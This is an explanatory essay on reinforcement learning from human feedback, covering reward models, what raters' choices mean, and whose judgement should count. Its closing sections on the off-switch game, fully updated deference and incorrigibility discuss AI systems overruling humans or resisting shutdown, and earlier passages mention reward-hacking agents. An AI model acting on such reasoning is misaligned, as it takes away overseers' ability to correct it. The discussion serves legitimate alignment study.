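# Human feedback as the source of value in AI training: can raters' preferences stand in for human values?

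## How do raters' choices train a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of what it produces. Raters, who may be paid by a company or be ordinary users of a chatbot, compare two or more of the model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT in 2022, and many leading language models since have gone through some form of it, although human ratings are now one training signal among several. Developers hope that raters' judgements carry human values into the model, but how far they can do so depends partly on how the procedure uses each rater's choice.

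### Goals that people recognise but cannot write down

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next word, which is a different skill from answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF) (2026) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large model with only this initial training gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. A model that had also been through RLHF and other later training answered in two sentences and stopped.

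Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward, could teach the better behaviour if somebody could write the reward as a formula, but nobody knows how to do that for much of what people want. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot could satisfy a rough definition without doing what the programmer wanted. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a racing game in which an agent that had learned to maximise its score drove in circles and never finished the race. A robot can also be trained from human demonstrations, but people cannot demonstrate a task for a robot whose body is nothing like theirs.

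Christiano and colleagues asked people only to recognise the behaviour they wanted. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. The researchers chose comparisons over absolute scores because people gave comparisons much more consistently. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight robotics tasks that, unlike the backflip, had a reward formula, 700 human comparisons trained agents nearly as well as the formula. Results on Atari games were more mixed.

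Written answers raise the same difficulty. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert presents two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side. Unlike the question of who is president, the question of which poem is better has no factual answer, but a reader can still choose one. Lambert also points out in *Preference Data* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

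### From a prompt to a reward model

The procedure for language models took its standard form with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and first had them write good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained the language model GPT-3 on these answers, which covered about 13,000 prompts, to produce the starting model.

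Most prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine candidate answers, following written instructions. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each comparison became a piece of preference data, which records a prompt, two answers and the one the contractor ranked higher. To save money, the researchers sent most comparisons to only one contractor each, even though two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

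The next step was to train the reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number instead of predicting a word. InstructGPT's reward model learned from raters' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 with no human labels, the reward model scored each answer in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable.

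A model stands in for the raters during training because trial and error needs many more judgements than people can supply. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Almost all of the reward is therefore a prediction of what a rater would have chosen. By the raters' own standard, InstructGPT, which was trained this way, was a large improvement on GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

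### What the score means

Reward models usually rest on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model every answer has a hidden score, r, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

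Chess ratings work similarly, as Christiano and colleagues note. The gap in Elo points between two players gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. An answer can therefore win every comparison and still be false if the alternatives were worse.

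Training a reward model adjusts its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison has a loss, which training reduces, equal to −ln P(chosen over rejected). The loss is small when the chosen response has a clearly higher score and large when the rejected one does. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the average loss is −0.75 ln P − 0.25 ln(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives to A being chosen. This is lowest at P = 0.75, which is odds of 3 to 1, so the score gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

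The gap between A's and B's scores doesn't show whether raters are divided or undecided. It is the same whether three quarters of them firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or every rater finds the two hard to separate and picks A three times in four.

### Training against the score

If training chased the score alone, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training looks for the model that maximises

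average score of its answers − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of ln(new probability / starting probability). The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour, even when moving further would raise its score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the trained model can end up giving only a single high-scoring answer.

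Christiano and colleagues kept their reward model accurate by collecting fresh comparisons throughout training. When they instead collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up the same rally endlessly.

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(score / β), with everything rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For any two answers this gives a simple rule:

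new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / β)

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation uses this solution in reverse. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its starting probability, then adjusts the language model directly until the formula makes the raters' choices probable. The method aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

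The rule also shows how the preference of the 75% who chose A affects the trained model's answers. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, so the odds of A are 0.25. The strength of training, or optimisation pressure, is 1/β. At strength 1, the score gap of ln 3 multiplies the odds by 3, to 0.75, and the model gives A about 43% of the time. At strength 2, the odds are multiplied by 3 squared, to 2.25, and A's share is about 69%. At strength 4, it is about 95%.

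None of these figures matches the raters' 75/25 split, and the objective isn't designed to reproduce it. A model that started out even between A and B would reach that split at strength 1. The model in the example reaches it at a strength of about 2.3, and at higher strengths it gets closer to giving A every time. In real training, a model chooses among a vast number of possible answers and the algorithm only approximates the optimum, but the tendency is the same. The raters' split fixes the score gap, and the developer's choice of β then determines how close the model comes to always giving the answer the majority prefers.

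### Where the parts came from

The scoring and the maximising came from different sciences. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the idea of a measurable preference through philosophy and economics. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 included advice to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham later proposed a calculus of pleasures and pains, and Frank Ramsey quantified preference and belief in 1931. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, a single numerical scale can represent them. This theorem seems to justify using a reward model. One condition is that the person can compare any two options, and another is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

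The optimiser derives from control theory, the engineering of systems that must keep to a target. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on an equation that Richard Bellman published in 1957 for finding the best series of decisions. Control engineers typically try to minimise something they can measure, such as the energy a machine uses, and the problem often has a definite best solution. Lambert and colleagues object that a model of human preferences has no such solution, and that RLHF adopted the methods of control theory without meeting the conditions under which their guarantees hold.

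In *Lecture 8* of a course on the method, Lambert goes further and argues that essentially none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions hold for raters. Their preferences drift while they work, shift with the way a choice is framed, and can be circular, so that a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This seems a strong objection to treating the score as a measure of how good an answer is, but it is a weaker objection to using the score to predict raters' choices. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted about 72% of the choices of the raters they had learned from and about 70% of other raters' choices, which is close to the rate at which raters agree among themselves.

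### Click, preference, interest and value

Because of these mixed origins, the word "value" has two meanings. In reinforcement learning it is an estimate of future reward, and in ethics it is something a person or community holds to be good or important and can give reasons for. The phrase "human values" uses the ethical sense, which is easy to confuse with at least three other things.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a mole that has changed colour. One answer says that most moles are harmless, the other tells him to see a doctor this week, and he clicks the button beside the reassuring one. Unless he clicked by mistake, the click reflects his preference, which is how he ranks the two answers. His interest is what is good for him, which here is probably seeing the doctor. His values may include honesty, and he might well explain to a friend why he would always want to hear bad news straight.

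Training data record only a rater's click or rating, which may be a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or a mark on an eight-point scale that developers then reduce to a win or a loss. These records are noisy. Lambert shows a pair of ChatGPT answers so similar in content that a developer would learn little from a choice between them, and Christiano and colleagues assumed in their model a 10% chance that a rater responds at random.

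Even an accurate record of what people prefer would not show what is in their interests or what they value. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. Preferences also depend on how a person currently understands the options, whereas values, according to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), are criteria that people use in choosing and that are more than means to some further end. Gabriel distinguishes preferences from instructions, intentions, interests and values, and adds that people can be mistaken, so their existing choices cannot by themselves settle how an AI ought to behave.

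Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's requests. They follow instructions that a company's researchers wrote, and often have to guess what the person making the request wanted. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

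Raters' preferences can stand in for human values only if raters' choices express real preferences, and those preferences follow from what people value or at least serve the interests of those the model affects. Both conditions must still hold once training pushes the model hard towards whatever raters tend to choose.

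## Does human feedback report what is good or decide it?

Developers who train a model on raters' choices treat those choices as valuable, and there are at least four explanations of where that value comes from. It may be conventional, in that developers have settled on ratings as their standard for a good answer, and perhaps nothing further justifies them. It may come from facts about what is good that raters detect. It may be constitutive, meaning that human attitudes make things good, so feedback can report only what people value. Or it may come from the standing of the people who give the ratings, as a citizen's vote counts even if it is unwise.

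These explanations lead to different decisions when raters and developers disagree. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get through a ten-day water fast, and it gives practical advice with a list of warning signs. The developers find the answer acceptable, because people set on fasting will probably do it anyway and are safer with advice. But 70 of 100 raters mark it as harmful.

### What a click means

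A rater's click, like other instructions to a machine, has no meaning without a convention for interpreting it. In the racing game whose agent drove in circles, the agent's reward was its score. Taken literally, that reward was an instruction to collect points on any track and by any means. It could also be read as evidence of what the programmers wanted. On the tracks they had in mind, collecting points probably went with winning, so wanting points and wanting to win would explain their choice of reward about equally well. A system that treated the reward as evidence could notice a track where the two goals conflict, and then ask the programmers or drive in a way that does reasonably well on both.

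The Bradley-Terry model is also a convention for interpreting raters' choices. It treats every influence on a rater other than the quality of the answers as random error. If raters regularly favour long answers, for example, the formula has no separate term for that preference, so length becomes part of what the score measures.

The instructions given to raters also change what a rating means. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, collects instructions that look similar but call for different judgements. A rater who marks down the fasting advice is making a claim about the company's rules if asked which answer best fits company policy, about public opinion if asked whether most people would object to the advice, and about fasting if asked whether, given what they know, the advice is harmful. If the rater is asked whether the system should be able to give such advice at all,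 the rating is closer to a vote.

The contractors who worked on InstructGPT had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". These instructions leave open whether their ratings report what is good or decide it. Coyne thinks that instructions like these produce a mix of different judgements, and that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

The meaning of a rater's click depends on convention, but whether the chosen response is good need not. Similarly, people had to agree on where to put zero on a thermometer, but their agreement doesn't change how hot or cold it is.

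### Can raters be wrong?

Someone who thinks the worth of feedback is entirely a matter of convention would say that ratings are the standard because developers use them as the standard. This is partly true as a description of practice. Developers often judge a reward model by how well it predicts ratings it was not trained on, and in that test a rating cannot be wrong.

If human feedback decided what is good, it could never be wrong. If 70 raters called a piece of fasting advice harmful today and 70 called it harmless tomorrow, the advice would become harmless, even though it was just as dangerous to the people who followed it. Developers treat ratings as fallible. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, dismissed a few raters for very poor work in a 2022 project, and OpenAI tested its contractors before hiring them.

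On a purely conventional account, the only possible mistakes are breaches of the rules, as when a cashier accepts a forged note or a rater misreads the instructions. Nobody could complain that raters followed the rules faithfully and rewarded bad answers as a result, yet that complaint makes sense and is sometimes correct. The comparison with money also fails because a banknote benefits its holder when other people agree to accept it, while an agreement among developers to train on ratings does nothing comparable for the person about to stop eating, who had no part in it.

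### Three roles for a rater

If convention alone can't explain why ratings matter, developers need another reason to heed them. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters may play, often without anyone having chosen between them. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may give evidence about something independent of the designers, such as a fact or a community's opinion. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide what the system does. Each role calls for a different rating process.

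| Role | Whom to choose | How to word the question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or by how far raters agree | Usually one verdict, with disagreement treated as error |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, is this harmful? | By how far raters agree | Usually one verdict |
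| Evidence of a community's opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

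InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. OpenAI's researchers were open about aligning the model to their own preferences. They settled hard cases in a shared chat room and preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

If the panel in the fasting case has this role, the 70 raters have made a mistake, and the designers may overrule them and perhaps rewrite the instructions. The feedback is only as good as the designers' judgement. If the designers are wrong about fasting, conscientious raters will spread the error to thousands of other answers.

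That may be good enough for some purposes. Coyne thinks a company is entitled to decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since the product and reputation are its own. Extension also leaves the company clearly responsible for any harm. He sees a risk of elitism and paternalism in letting a few developers decide matters that affect other people more seriously.

### Reporting a fact

If the panel's ratings were evidence of what is good, the designers would have to take them more seriously. They could disagree with the 70 raters, but it would be irrational to ignore them. Arguments for consulting many raters often use the Condorcet jury theorem. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether an answer is harmful, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

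Under the same assumptions, someone who began undecided about the fasting advice should end up at odds of about 11 million to one that it is harmful. Each vote multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and 40 votes for "harmful" remain after opposing votes cancel out. Nobody should be that sure, because the raters read the same answer and many of them will have heard the same things about fasting, so they will tend to make the same errors. And if each rater is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the answer sounds more alarming than it is, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

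Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, observe that real voters almost never meet the theorem's original conditions, though versions with weaker conditions exist. They add that supporters of an expert-only panel could also appeal to the theorem, and that it applies only where there is a correct answer to find. Raters' independence is also easy to lose. Anthropic's 2022 project let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping for the wisdom of the crowd, but the researchers discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel. Coyne thinks this diluted the raters' judgement with the researchers' own, although he allows that it may have been necessary.

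If ratings matter only as evidence, better evidence should replace them. This seems right for questions of fact. The designers would learn more about the danger from hospital records of people who had fasted, or from several doctors, than from a panel of 100 members of the public, so the panel could not fairly complain if the designers stopped consulting it.

But people without credentials sometimes provide better evidence. Coyne argues that outsiders can fail to foresee how a decision will harm a group, drawing on standpoint epistemology, the view that what people can know depends partly on their social position. Someone who has had an eating disorder might notice that readers could treat the warning signs as targets. A panel meant to find harms should therefore include a wide range of people, even if it doesn't mirror the population.

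Sometimes raters are asked about a fact that depends on people's opinions. In Coyne's view, whether it is offensive to quote a word from a popular song depends on a community's standards. If 70% of a representative sample object, the finding is that percentage, and the label "offensive" alone would omit how many people objected. Agreement among raters would be a poor test of accuracy here, because a representative sample of a divided public will also be divided.

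### Good because people value it

A community's standards of offence may consist in what its members think. Philosophers have long asked whether goodness in general is like that. In Plato's dialogue, Euthyphro tells Socrates that the holy is what the gods love. Socrates objects that the gods disagree, so the same act would be both holy and unholy. Euthyphro then revises his definition to what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether they love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro answers that they love it because it is holy, so his definition fails, because their love cannot be what makes it holy.

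Raters can disagree, as the gods do in Plato's *Euthyphro*, and here they split 70/30 over whether the fasting advice is harmful. Unanimity would still leave the harder problem of whether their judgment makes the advice harmful or reports that it is. If all 100 raters called the advice harmful because it was dangerous, the danger would be the reason to change it, and their agreement would only have revealed that danger.

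The philosopher David Lewis defended a careful version of the opposite view in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), which first appeared in 1989. Lewis argues that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He says that a theory of this form has to specify what valuing is, what sorts of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the link between values and dispositions holds necessarily.

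Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, sets out several of Lewis's answers. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes the craving would go away desires to smoke but doesn't value smoking. The ideal conditions are a kind of imaginative acquaintance with the thing. "We" covers everyone who shares the relevant dispositions, which in the extreme case could be the speaker alone.

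Even if Lewis is right, raters do not make an answer good by clicking on it. A click is at best fallible evidence of what they would want to want after vividly imagining the outcome, such as a tenth day without food. It doesn't record even what they want to want now. Lewis himself accepts that we can be wrong about value. The constitutive account therefore has much the same practical implication as the evidence account, which is that developers should find people who understand what they are judging and correct them when they don't.

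The two accounts differ in what the evidence is about. The physical danger of a long fast doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to it, but for Lewis, whether it is better to respect an adult's decision to fast or to discourage it might depend on human dispositions. If these still differed under ideal conditions, there might be no answer that holds for everyone. Another worry is that if people had been differently disposed, different things would have been good. Lewis says his theory does not quite imply this but "comes too close for comfort".

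### Procedures that make a result right

When people keep disagreeing and no further fact would settle the matter, a fair way of deciding may be the best anyone can offer. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, explains when a procedure can determine the right result rather than just search for it. If several people want equal slices of a cake, equality is a standard independent of the procedure, and having the person who cuts the cake take the last slice reliably meets it. A criminal trial also has an independent standard, since the defendant either committed the crime or did not, but no rules of evidence can guarantee the correct verdict. Gambling has no independent standard for who should end up with the money, so any distribution is fair as long as the bets are fair and voluntary and nobody cheats.

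A panel that judges whether the fasting advice will injure people resembles a trial, since it can reach the wrong verdict. A panel that decides how much risk a chatbot should help adults take may be more like a series of fair bets. Rawls insists that in such cases the procedure must be carried out. Fair bets could produce almost any distribution of money, but they make a distribution fair only if it actually resulted from them. For the same reason, a panel that never met could not fairly settle how much risk to allow, even if a system could predict what it would have decided.

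Many decisions involve both reporting and deciding. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges, who begin from statutes and earlier cases. When these support more than one ruling, a judge has to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this as striking a balance between competing interests. Similarly, raters with written instructions report what the instructions require, but have to decide for themselves when the instructions don't settle the question.

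### Do paid raters have any authority?

If raters had authority, their judgments would give designers a reason to act even if the designers remained unconvinced, just as an arbitrator's ruling binds a company that still believes it was right. If the panel in the fasting case had this authority, the designers would have to change the chatbot, or at least could not refuse merely because they disagreed.

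Coyne does not think a lone rater has the power to decide what is good. He suggests that a group might acquire it, as a "mini-legislature", if the group is a random or representative selection of the public and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. Fairness might require more than a simple vote count, such as extra weight for a minority that would otherwise lose every time. Coyne gives jury learning as an example of the authority role. In this method, the developer states openly which groups should decide and in what proportions.

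Most raters seem far from having this kind of authority, since a company recruits them, pays them, writes their questions and chooses how to add up the answers. Coyne replies that an organisation can create a body with power over itself, as governments do when they set up independent agencies, and that designers can fix the questions and the counting rule and then not interfere. By "authority" he means only the ability to give other people a somewhat binding reason, even when they disagree. He also considers the objection that a rater who calls an answer harmful is stating a belief and not deciding anything. He thinks that in hard and open-ended cases, applying the word is often a decision about what counts as harmful, though the result must still be a reasonable view of what harm is.

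The comparison with agencies is a good answer to the claim that paid raters could never have authority, but it gives little reason to think that most of the raters companies have used do have it. A regulator would hardly be independent if the government appointed only people who agreed with it, and OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers. Coyne accepts this point and calls a mixture of extension and authority flatly inconsistent. He finds evidence and authority easier to combine. Citing the philosopher David Estlund, he notes that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

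It is also doubtful that the designers' consent is enough. It may bind the designers, but the chatbot's users have not agreed to anything, so the panel's claim to authority over them rests entirely on random selection. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats this problem as separate from alignment. It says legitimacy concerns what gives somebody the right to set a system's objectives, and whether the people living under the system accept that right. Social media platforms, for example, were useful to the public without having its authorisation.

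Steingrüber and Baum explain why anyone would want political authority here. Reasonable people disagree about what an AI should do, and even about whether such questions have right answers, so developers cannot prove that they have chosen correctly. Supporters of a democratic approach hope to make up for this by giving everyone affected a say. To show that justice requires this, they would have to show that a model's norms can coerce its users, that the coercion would be illegitimate, that public participation would make it legitimate, and that deferring to experts would not. Steingrüber and Baum think this is hard to show, and suggest combining expert judgement with public input. They also regard RLHF as a technique for putting norms into a model, whoever chose them, so using human raters does not by itself make a system democratic.

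Even a legitimate process can produce bad norms. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, points out that majorities have supported discrimination. It also doubts that current practice is very democratic, because a model trained on "aggregate preference" has learned from whichever preferences a company happened to sample with its ratings budget.

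### A panel that OpenAI consulted

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes what the company did when the public disagreed with it. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and asked each to rank four answers to each of at least five prompts, on subjects where people might reasonably differ. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

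OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was least likely to adopt changes to the most fundamental rules.

A panel is advisory if the company can set its views aside on principle. This panel supplied evidence about public opinion, and OpenAI had sensible reasons not to treat that evidence as final. Participants had judged individual prompts without considering, for instance, whether a permissive rule might allow mass manipulation. Yet OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped, which sounds more like giving the public authority than asking for its advice.

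Coyne warns against mismatches of this kind. When a company implies that the public made a decision that the company actually made, the public appears to share responsibility for any harm, although the company is still responsible for nearly all of it. OpenAI does list legitimacy among the limitations of the exercise, but its stated concern is that people may find the automated steps hard to interpret. Even if the process had been fully transparent, OpenAI would still have made the final decision.

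### Splitting the question

Coyne recommends that developers replace the single judgement of whether an answer is harmful or helpful with narrower questions, and give each to the people with the best claim to answer it. For example, who won the 2020 American presidential election is a matter of fact, but he would have representatives of the public decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on it or decline to answer.

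In the fasting case, doctors could look for medical errors, and people who have had eating disorders could look for dangers the doctors missed. A survey could measure how many people consider such advice irresponsible, and the company could choose the tone. Well-informed people may never agree on whether a chatbot should help an adult with a risky fast at all, and on that question a representative panel seems to have a better claim to decide than either the designers or the doctors. The 70 raters might have disagreed with the designers about any of these points, and a button marked "harmful" would not show which.

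Somebody still has to combine the separate judgements into one training signal, which means deciding how much weight to give medical risk against an adult's freedom to take that risk. Coyne admits that his proposal leaves this open. Designers could set the weights themselves, look for evidence about what they should be, or let representatives of the public choose them.

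## Does human feedback lose its worth once a system has learned from it?

If ratings matter as evidence, they are worth collecting only while somebody can learn something new from them. A doctor who already knows what a blood test will show has no medical reason to order it. InstructGPT's reward models predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater's choices did. If a later system predicted them perfectly, its developers might wonder why they should keep collecting ratings.

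### What a system gains by asking

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better someone can expect to do if they learn it before acting than if they act now. The value is zero if nothing they might learn would change what they do.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to machines that serve people. Its model, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the human wants, which at the start only the human knows. A robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, rather than come to want coffee itself. Both players do better when the robot knows what the human wants, so the robot has a reason to ask questions and the human has a reason to teach.

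To teach a robot what she values, a person may have to act differently than she would alone. In an example from "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a person makes two items of stationery while a robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that inferred from this that she generally prefers paperclips would make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own two items, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

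### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot of this kind would let a human turn it off. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The human's feedback is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4.

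If the robot later learns enough to put the probability at 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. Feedback then adds only 0.1, so the robot should not wait if the delay would lose more than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

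Real people make mistakes. The table shows what happens if the human misjudges the action 20% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Human's error rate | Act at once | Wait | Worth of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 20% | 9.8 | 7.9 | −1.9 |

With these payoffs, and a probability p of at least one half, feedback from a human with error rate e is worth 10 × (1 − p − e). This is positive only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own estimated error rate, 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure does better, by its own estimate, to overrule a human who errs one time in five. Overruling the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

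The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, the expected value for a robot that was 99% sure would be −0.1 if it acted, 0 if it switched itself off, and 5.92 if it waited for the same fallible human to decide. So even a very confident system can have good reason to ask, provided its estimates allow for a possible disaster in the remaining 1%.

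The human's error rate may also change with the stakes. The off-switch paper uses a formula in which people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. Under that formula, someone who errs 20% of the time with 10 units at stake would err about once in a million times with 100 at stake, which is hard to believe. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of human error, on the grounds that such assumptions are typically unrealistic.

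Even a careful human may lack the information to give useful feedback. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has detected a shelf bracket about to give way, which its operator can't see. She knows only that grasping the item is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and that there is a 30% chance of a fault. The grasp is therefore worth +49 to her on average, so if the robot asks, she will tell it to go ahead. Asking helps only if she understands that the robot asks when something is wrong.

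### Obedience that fades with learning

The off-switch game has a single decision, whereas a real assistant would learn from many. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that receives an order at every step and uses the orders to infer what the human wants. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human. The paper also proves that if a person is less than perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model of that person can do better than one that always obeys.

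The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. In simulations where the model left out something the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes the human would have been better off if it had obeyed every order. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more general objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. Shutting down looks better to the AI than guessing again, because people will then pursue what they want themselves. But resisting looks better still,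 if the AI can then learn everything possible about what people want and act on that.

The same option exists in the off-switch game if the robot can learn whether its action is good without the human's decision, perhaps by reading her messages. Learning first and then acting is worth 6, minus any loss from the learning itself. Waiting for a perfect judge is also worth 6, and waiting for one who errs 20% of the time is worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their model that the human's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to seek information, but a reason to leave the human in control only if the robot can't get that information some other way at a smaller loss.

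Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, replied to Yudkowsky in the same article. He said an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the right one from the start. An AI that began with a broad range of possible goals would act cautiously and ask permission while in doubt. Even if its final model of human values were slightly wrong and people got only 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than they could unaided.

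Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop investigating when it expects that further evidence won't be worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to settle on something far from human values.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that they disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell accepts that an AI with a fixed goal it was certain of would not want people to switch it off. He thinks this would do little harm because a well-designed AI would be right, or nearly right, by the time it became certain. But his 99.9% figure is an assumption about how much damage a small error does, and he gives no argument that small errors in a learned goal will usually have small effects.

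### Systems that are sure and wrong

An ordinary programming mistake could produce an AI that nobody can correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and can advise the AI. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the AI counts the −50 outcome as +54. A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because it counts both possible outcomes as worth at least 2. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5% of games and lowers the average score by 2.5, which is more than all the other games can add to it.

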